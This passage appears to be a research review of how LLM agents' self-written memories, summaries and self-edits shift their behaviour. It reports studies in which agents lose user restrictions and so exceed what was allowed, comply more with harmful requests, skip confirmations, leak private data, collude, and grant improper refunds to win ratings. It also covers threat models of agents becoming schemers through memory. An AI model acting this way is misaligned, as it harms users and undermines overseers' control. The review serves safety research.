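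Older experiments found that repeated rewriting can shift a text in a consistent direction, though not this one in particular. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues passed a text down a chain of models, each rewriting the version it received. They tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and found attractors, or levels towards which the texts drifted. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger under open-ended instructions than under tightly constrained ones. The models are now old, and writing a summary to continue a task is more constrained than retelling a story, so the tone of an agent's notes may drift less.

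There is better evidence that models overgeneralise. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models described results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. This tendency could add up over many rewrites, but they did not test repeated summaries. The puzzle notes are a clear exception, because they fitted only the examples they came from. The variety of tasks a model has seen seems to matter, since notes on varied tasks lost the conditions under which they applied, while notes on similar tasks became too narrow.

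Kwon found that the memory products mem0 and LangMem turn tentative remarks into flat statements. The pattern is less consistent for length. Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory shrank to almost nothing in one run, but the WebShop routines did harm as they accumulated.

The best-supported claim is that repeated summaries lose the limits on how an agent should work before they lose its aims. Both compaction studies found heavy losses among instructions about how to work, and the one that compared these with instructions about what to build found a sixfold difference. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the work, and the work can continue without the rules.

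Aims may also survive summarizing better than limits because the transcript mentions them more often, even if the model gives them no more weight. A request for a login page comes up again whenever the agent works on the page. If the agent obeys an instruction to leave the payment code alone, that instruction doesn't come up again. By the time of the summary, the transcript may contain fifty mentions of the page and one of the prohibition. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating a condition made it more likely to survive, which fits this explanation. A researcher could test whether repetition or a preference for aims is responsible by stating aims once and limits many times, but neither study did so.

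Under either explanation, most of the lost instructions restrict the agent, so an agent that loses them will tend to do more than the user allowed. Summaries might lose permissions just as easily, which would make an agent ask too often, but neither study reports permissions separately.

This loss is also fairly easy to reduce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting conditions into a separate list, which the system attached to each summary. The list held over 90% of the conditions in all three kinds of session, so even a small model can recognise a rule when that is its only task. In multiple-choice tests, agents given the list complied with 93 to 96% of the conditions, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction.

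Shah and Kathrotia conclude more broadly that rewriting, not shortening, causes the loss of constraints. They cite a study in which agents solved as many tasks when old tool results were replaced with placeholders as they did with summarising. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the user's original instructions in the context, so neither could have lost the rules in them. The result is a good reason to leave the user's instructions unchanged, but it provides little evidence about the effects of rewriting.

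### Keeping the transcripts and discarding the lessons

An agent might do better to keep its transcripts than to rely on summaries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared lessons from several systems with a memory that put past transcripts in the context. Across seven combinations of model and benchmark, using all the transcripts beat the lessons in 25 of 28 comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini in ALFWorld, for example, the success rate was 54% without memory, between 58% and 85% with lessons, and 90% with the transcripts.

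In another experiment, agents could choose whether to keep a raw episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. They kept most episodes, wrote few lessons and did better than agents that had to write lessons every time. Removing the option to write lessons made no difference, but accuracy fell back to its level without memory when the raw episodes were removed.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose a compromise called Anti-Persistence. The agent stores transcripts and their outcomes permanently. For a new task, it retrieves up to five similar transcripts and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them: a pattern of actions that worked, a plan, or a warning drawn from failures. It chooses between these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and it discards any guidance after the task.

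A bad lesson can return after someone deletes it from an agent's memory. Suppose a mistaken note tells an office agent to avoid the export tool. The agent writes its own script for every export, and its transcripts record one successful script after another. If someone then deletes the note, the agent may well conclude, the next time it draws lessons from its transcripts, that scripts are the way to export tables. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction.

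They tested the design with three open-weight models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Transcripts only | 53.5% |
| Transcripts and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Adding stored lessons to the transcripts lowered success by 4 points, which may be partly because the lessons left less room for transcripts in a limited context. In a more direct test, storing temporary guidance for later tasks reduced success in all four settings. Success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama 4 Scout in ALFWorld, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

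The advantage over plain transcripts is less secure because it depends on a setting for how quickly the agent discounts old results when it chooses what kind of guidance to write. With plain transcripts, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 84.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 50.7% of WebShop tasks. At the setting's default of 0.998, the figures were 96.0% and 54.0%. At 0.990, they fell to 87.3% and 44.7%, which removed most of the advantage on ALFWorld and left WebShop below the plain-transcript result.

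Anti-Persistence also does not fully prevent error reproduction. In the export example, the old transcripts would still be full of scripts, and the agent could draw the same bad lesson from them each time. The design only ensures that the agent has to draw the lesson again, with any newer evidence in the store also available.

### When the transcripts no longer fit

Most of the evidence for raw transcripts comes from games and shopping tasks with short episodes. A single run of ProgramBench produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, so a handful of these transcripts would overflow a context window of a million tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that keeping everything cannot work in the long term. An agent with thousands of episodes needs some way to combine them, and a lesson can apply to a situation that resembles no single episode.

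Leaving a fact out can do as much harm as recording it badly. Liu and Zhao gave models questions that depended on one remembered fact and supplied the correct note, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct note, the distorted note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no note raised it by 93 to 99.5.

On the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 could write good lessons when it worked from all the original material in one pass. This suggests that an agent could consolidate with less damage by archiving its transcripts and writing lessons only occasionally, from the archive instead of from the previous lessons. The approach would resemble the periodic check against an unaltered log that Lam and colleagues proposed. It would take more computation, and the agent would again have to work in batches if the archive were too large to read in one pass.

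When asked to check each new note against the history before storing it, the models that Liu and Zhao tested still let through 59 to 90% of the unsupported notes. An archive is only useful if the agent consults it well. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and put its location in the summary, scores did not improve. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with the file and 0.38 without it.

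## Has biased recording been shown to change an agent's values?

No study has yet shown that biased recording changes an agent's values. Several have found that agents act less safely with accumulated memories than without them, and in some of them the agents wrote the memories themselves. But a shift in behavior counts as a change of values only if it appears across unrelated tasks and doesn't depend on a false belief or a lost skill. Attributing the shift to recording also requires showing that the notes had an effect the episodes alone would not have had. Every experiment so far leaves out at least one of these tests.

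### The argument that memory changes alignment

The idea that memory can change an agent's values is older than most of the evidence for it. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an AI that can remember its own conclusions may not keep the alignment it had on release. For example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people. If it stores that conclusion, it will apply the same principles very differently from then on. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

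In both examples a belief changes but the value may not, since the child may have cared about animals all along. Herd claims that such beliefs functionally change an agent's goals, and that may be all that matters to anyone dealing with the agent. The distinction between beliefs and values matters more when trying to correct the agent, because evidence can correct a false belief about a tool, but no log will settle whether an AI is a person.

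Herd also doubts that developers can easily block this kind of learning, because an agent stores a dangerous conclusion the same way as a useful one, such as which folder the reports go in. He expects that reflection might make an agent's values more coherent, which could help or harm. His evidence was anecdotal, mostly reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and he wrote that he had neither studied these reports in depth nor reproduced them. He proposed testing the idea in simple text environments, with the limited memory systems that already existed.

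Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* builds on Herd's post and describes a worse outcome. An AI that at first schemes (secretly works against the people in charge) only occasionally, or not at all, might become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. This is a threat model, and the experiments below concern much milder changes.

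### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

The largest reported change comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, on a benchmark of real software bugs for three rounds and had it distil strategies from its attempts. They then put those strategies in the agent's context and asked it to write harmful code.

| | Refused | Produced a successful attack |
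|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its own strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the second row, the agent neither refused nor succeeded on 25% of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in harm. The warning told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide independently. It restored about 12 of the 45 percentage points by which the refusal rate had fallen, which suggests that part of the effect came from the agent treating its notes as instructions.

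This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the recording from the effect of the experience. Shao and colleagues compared a memory containing strategies with an empty one, so the raw transcripts of the bug fixes might have had the same effect. Any long text about programming might also have made a harmful request look like another coding task. The result comes from a single model.

As described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect and ruled out prompt length as the explanation. They also tested more models. They first tried Agent Workflow Memory, before ReasoningBank, on a fixed set of transcripts from harmless tasks. With the resulting routines in memory, agents carried out harmful requests more often in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. The rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 to 12 on the household benchmark and 2 to 7 on the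 third.

The evidence for any one model can be weak. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ReasoningBank, the published breakdown of causes is consistent with 11 BrowserART tasks flipping from safe to unsafe. The model's overall rate rose by only 5 points, or 5 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, so if those 11 were all the safe-to-unsafe flips, about 6 tasks must have flipped the other way. A split of 11 to 6 could easily be chance. The consistency across models is more convincing, although the 21 results are not independent because the models faced the same tasks.

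The agents also got worse as they retrieved more notes per task. Their safety did not recover with experience, and it kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues added notes from 50 harmful tasks. When those notes described carrying out the tasks, GPT-4o became even less safe. When they described refusals, the rise in harmful actions mostly disappeared, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. An agent that had come to care more about avoiding harm would have no reason to refuse harmless work. The pattern looks more like the agent imitating whichever response, acting or refusing, was common in its notes.

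Even so, these results come closer to showing a change of values than most. The harmful request is explicit, so the agent doesn't need a false belief to carry it out, and finishing the task conflicts directly with avoiding harm. But the agents learned and were tested in the same kind of setting, either a browser or a household, and nobody checked whether they had also become more willing to act in other settings. The study also has no condition with raw transcripts, so the shift could come from the experience itself rather than from the notes.

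### Agents that edit their own instructions and tools

An agent can also store what it has learned as standing instructions or as code. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated personal assistant that can access an invented user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The assistant works through ordinary tasks, is told whether it completed them, and may then edit one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its procedures for keeping memory, or its reusable tools. The researchers then switch off editing and give it more tasks that it could complete safely. A paired agent does the same tasks but can never edit itself.

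The three models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had edited themselves acted unsafely in 316 of 720 later tasks (44%), for example by revealing private details to the wrong person or skipping a confirmation. The paired agents acted unsafely in none. The edits also raised task completion from 36% to 47%.

The zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with tests that the paired agent had passed, then had a model rewrite each one up to five times to find a version that only the self-edited agent would fail. A fairer comparison counts every version they tried. The self-edited agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the paired agents failed 833 (24%). The 8-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the rewrites were still meant to make the self-edited agents fail, so it does not estimate the difference in ordinary use. Kimi K2.5,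 one of the models tested, also rewrote the tasks and judged the results.

Agents that had edited their tools had the highest failure rate, 56%, compared with 39% for those that had edited their instructions and 37% for those that had edited their memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have done so by default. An agent that later calls such a tool may leak private data without any change in its values, because the fault is in the code.

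The models' reasoning is a better hint of changed priorities. A model annotated 480 reasoning traces from Kimi K2.5, half of them from self-edited agents. It found that agents overrode a safety boundary in 39% of traces after self-editing and 21% without it, and kept unsupported claims in 70% after self-editing and 43% without it. Overriding a boundary could mean that the agent gives it less weight, but keeping an unsupported claim is an error of belief, and both were more common after self-editing.

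Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison only lets them attribute the difference between their agents to self-editing as a whole. To attribute it to one entry, they would need a second agent that differed only in that entry. To attribute it to the recording, they would also need an agent that carried its transcripts forward, whereas their paired agent carried nothing forward.

### Memories that the agents did not write

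In other experiments, the memories came from researchers or an automatic log. These experiments can show how a model responds to a given history, but not whether an agent would have written such a history itself.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the action that had earned good feedback was wrong. In one, a medical agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and report that leading models acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases. Without memory, no model acted unsafely. Reminding the models that the memories were only for reference lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8%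 to 51.4%.

They also let a customer service agent running Qwen2.5-72B build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, when it began to grant refunds that it should have refused. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded an unreasonable customer and received a high rating.

The record of that refund was accurate, so the change can be explained without a recording distortion. Correcting the facts would not help, because refunds do earn high ratings. In that respect, the shift is more like a change of values than a false belief, and the agent now seems to put ratings ahead of its employer's money. It may also have inferred that its employer wants high ratings. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because all its requests concerned customer service and it was a single run with ten requests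 per check.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose memory was a plain log of their decisions and rewards. In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first gained experience on easy problems, which rarely need the tool, and then faced hard ones. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training, with the methods DPO and GRPO, to use the tool when appropriate.

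| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no history | After five rounds | Accuracy, no history | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

All four models ended up worse off on the hard problems by the experiment's own payoffs, although Han and colleagues describe the agents as abandoning their training for self-interested strategies that earn more. The GRPO version saved about 0.2 units per problem by using the tool less but lost 0.7 through lower accuracy. An agent that cared only about reward would have kept using the tool. The agents mistakenly carried a habit from easy problems over to hard ones, while they could see a complete and accurate log.

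In another experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. In the paper's example, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four of the eight colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did, while the others' capital stayed the same. An agent therefore expects to gain by colluding if it thinks success is more likely than failure. When success required at least two or four colluders, early successes led more agents to collude in later rounds. When it required at least six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often to almost nothing.

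A change in each agent's estimate of what the others will do is enough to explain both results. In the one trace the paper prints, agents that had held back cite the number who colluded in the previous round as their reason to join. Training against collusion lowered the rate at first, from 76.8% to 35.7% with GRPO at a threshold of four, but the rate rose again as the log filled with successes. The episodes determined the direction of the change, and the agents wrote no notes that could have distorted them.

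### A user who skims novels

Stored descriptions of a user can affect an agent's choices in unrelated work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) placed personal details in an agent's memory and then gave it professional tasks (*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*). In one of the 105 scenarios, the memory mentions that the user skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The right setting for checking the data is "comprehensive", but an agent influenced by the memory may choose "quick".

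The researchers compared memories that suggested a trait, such as impatience or a taste for the cheapest option, with neutral memories of the same length and form. They counted how often the important settings moved to a worse value than the agent chose with no memory. Across eight models, an average of 38% to 83% of these settings got worse with the suggestive memories, compared with 5% to 12% with the neutral ones.

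These are worst cases by design, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the memories and revised them over several attempts to find the ones that affected GPT-5.2 most. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios with the same trait so that no words matched, the excess over neutral memory fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

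This experiment meets one condition that the others miss, because its tasks were unrelated to the episodes in memory and its settings involved real conflicts between speed or cost and safety. An alternative explanation is that the agent believed this user would want the quick option everywhere, which would be a false belief about the user and could leave the agent's own priorities unchanged.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the activity back the other way, the model chose the right setting in 49 of the 66 calls it had previously got wrong. The memories therefore seem to work much like an instruction, which is consistent with an agent doing what it thinks the user wants. But telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones removed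 only about 40% of its excess. The rest evidently didn't come from a considered judgement about the user's wishes, because the instruction would then have removed more of it.

Recording may have added to the drift in a version of the test that used real memory software. The software often stored the preference as a general directive, without its personal context. Memories that kept their context also caused drift, so losing the context can't be the whole cause.

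### Does the shift vanish when someone clears the memory?

One could argue that biased notes don't change an agent's values, because deleting the notes restores the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with two small pilots on whether restoring an agent's original description of itself also restores its earlier behaviour.

In the first pilot, GPT-4.1-mini started with a description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then talked to users who preferred speed and confidence, and decided which conversations to store. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memory. On five tasks, such as whether to deploy an urgent software fix, a judge model scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memory, and 5.4 after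 the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$

Tallam calls this preliminary because it rests on one family of models and five tasks. The memory also still contained evidence that users wanted fast, confident answers, so an agent may have been trying to please them without any change in its values.

The second pilot used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with three runs of each. It replaced the judge with a measure of how far an answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. By this measure, about 80% of the change remained after the restoration, well above the 30% threshold Tallam had set in advance.

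But the memory in this pilot was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written. The agent recorded nothing while it had the decisive description, so its memory could not have preserved that description. Tallam accepts that any change to the context might change the answers this much. The short entries may also have encouraged short answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration. The measure shows how much an answer changed but not in which direction, so an answer that had become more cautious could score the same as one that had become more decisive.

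Neither pilot tested restoring the description and clearing the memory together. Tallam points out that, for a model that keeps nothing between calls, doing both would recreate the starting input exactly, so the original behaviour would return by construction. Clearing the memory therefore removes the shift, as the sceptic says, but this is true of any agent with fixed weights, however its notes affected it, so it can't show whether the agent favoured different aims while it had the notes.

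Clearing an agent's notes is also less complete in practice than in an experiment, because the agent may have saved scripts, edited tools or sent messages that outlast the notes. An operator who deletes everything loses the useful notes too.

Another reply is that the agent is only playing a role suggested by its notes, an explanation Hall and colleagues accept for the agents that complained about their work. This is hard to rule out with a questionnaire, because the agent gives up nothing by staying in character. Role-play becomes less plausible if the agent gives something up for the supposed value in tasks unrelated to the role. An agent that did so in every session would meet the definition of value change used here, even if its behavior could still be called role-play.

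### An experiment that would isolate the recording

Suppose the office agent has ten episodes of exporting tables and clearing up files, in which users twice tell it not to bother asking and once praise it for finishing early. To isolate the effect of recording, a researcher could give these finished episodes to the same model under five conditions and then test it on something else. In four of them, the agent would receive a text about its past before the test. The table lists what each comparison with the agent's own note would show.

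| What the agent receives instead | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The combined effect of the experience and the recording |
| The full transcripts | What recording adds, mixed with effects of length and form |
| The same note, corrected for scope and accuracy | The effect of the distortion itself |
| A note from another agent's episodes | Whether these episodes matter, or any note of this kind would do |

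The test should use choices in unrelated tasks where acting on a value hurts the agent's results. For example, the agent might be booking travel and find a cheap fare that expires in ten minutes, while the manager who has to approve it is away for an hour. If it waits, it loses the fare and fails the task. Or it might find a mistake in work it has already handed in and have to lower its own score to report it. The task itself should state the rules, prices and consequences, so that the agent can decide without relying on beliefs from its notes. Each option should take a single simple action, so that the choice doesn't depend on a skill the agent may have lost.

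The researcher would then correct the factual errors in the note and repeat the test. They could add that the users had been talking about temporary files and had not waived approval for anything else. The added text must not include advice to ask first, because that would change the agent's choice directly. Agents that had the corrected note from the start should receive the same text, in case an extra paragraph has an effect of its own.

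In a hypothetical result, the agent buys the fare without approval in 40% of tasks with its own note and 18% with the checked note, so the distortion adds 22 percentage points. If the correction lowers the rate with the agent's own note to 20% and the other rate stays at 18%, a false belief explains nearly all of the increase. If the rate with its own note stays near 40%, the belief can't be the cause, and a change of values becomes a serious possibility. The researcher would still have to check that the shift appears in several kinds of task and lasts across sessions while the note is in memory.

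A reviewer who removes every overstatement from the checked note might also add warnings, and the comparison would then measure the effect of the warnings. Keeping the note's length and tone the same and not telling the reviewer what the test tasks are would help. Checking notes for scope may also miss the dangerous ones, since Liang and colleagues found that a note's rated scope hardly predicted the harm it did.

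### Why transcripts are an imperfect control

Liang and colleagues used full transcripts as their comparison, which is an imperfect control because transcripts also differ from notes in ways unrelated to distortion.

The most obvious difference between the note and the transcript is length. Ten sessions can run to many thousands of words, and a model may overlook a sentence in the middle of them that it would notice in a fifty-word note. Even an accurate note could therefore have a stronger effect than the transcript. Adding neutral text to the note would equalize the lengths, but the relevant sentence would still be harder to find in the transcript, because there it is surrounded by related material.

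The form of the record also matters. A transcript is a series of commands, outputs and remarks, while a note usually consists of instructions. Models are trained to follow instructions, so they may obey "don't ask for confirmation" more readily than they would infer the same rule from a conversation. The researcher could have the note rewritten as a plain account of events, or cut the transcript to the note's length, but either way someone would have to choose what to include, and that choice is already a form of recording.

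Comparing the agent's own note with the checked note avoids most of this, because both are short texts of the same kind about the same episodes. Conclusions should rest mainly on that comparison. The transcripts are still useful for testing whether the experience alone changes the agent's values at all.

### Twenty lineages

One note can be unusually forceful by chance, so the experiment has to repeat the writing as well as the test. In each complete run, or lineage, an agent starts with an empty memory, writes and rewrites its notes over the whole series of episodes, and then takes the test. The researcher would run 20 independent lineages and record whether each agent's own note moved its choices towards acting or towards caution, compared with the checked version.

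If errors were random in sign, each lineage would be equally likely to move either way, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 16 of the 20 would move in the same direction is

$2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{16} + \binom{20}{17} + \binom{20}{18} + \binom{20}{19} + \binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{2 \times 6196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.012$

or about 1.2%. The factor of 2 is there because the researcher would be equally interested in 16 lineages that became more cautious. A result like this would be good evidence of a directional push.

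A count below 16 would be much less informative, because the experiment could miss a real effect. If recording moved 90% of lineages in one direction, the experiment would reach 16 about 96% of the time. That probability would fall to 63% if recording moved 80% of lineages, and to 24% if it moved 70%. Adding test tasks to each lineage would make its measured direction more reliable, but it could not replace adding lineages, because all the tasks in a lineage depend on the same notes.

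Some lineages may not change at all, especially with models as steady as the three that did not follow their lessons from bad luck. Unchanged lineages give no evidence about direction and are usually left out. If five of the 20 showed no change, 13 of the other 15 would have to agree for the result to be at least as strong as 16 of 20. The researcher should also name the main outcome in advance, because with ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would reach 16 by luck is about 11%.

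All 20 lineages should share the same episodes, so that opposite effects from different episodes don't cancel out. The result would then apply only to those episodes, so a second batch of 20 could use mirrored ones, in which users thank the agent for asking first and complain when it doesn't. If the notes made agents more willing to act in both batches, the shift would come from the model or the writing instruction. If they made agents more willing to act in one batch and more cautious in the other, the direction of the shift would come from the episodes, and recording would only have amplified it.
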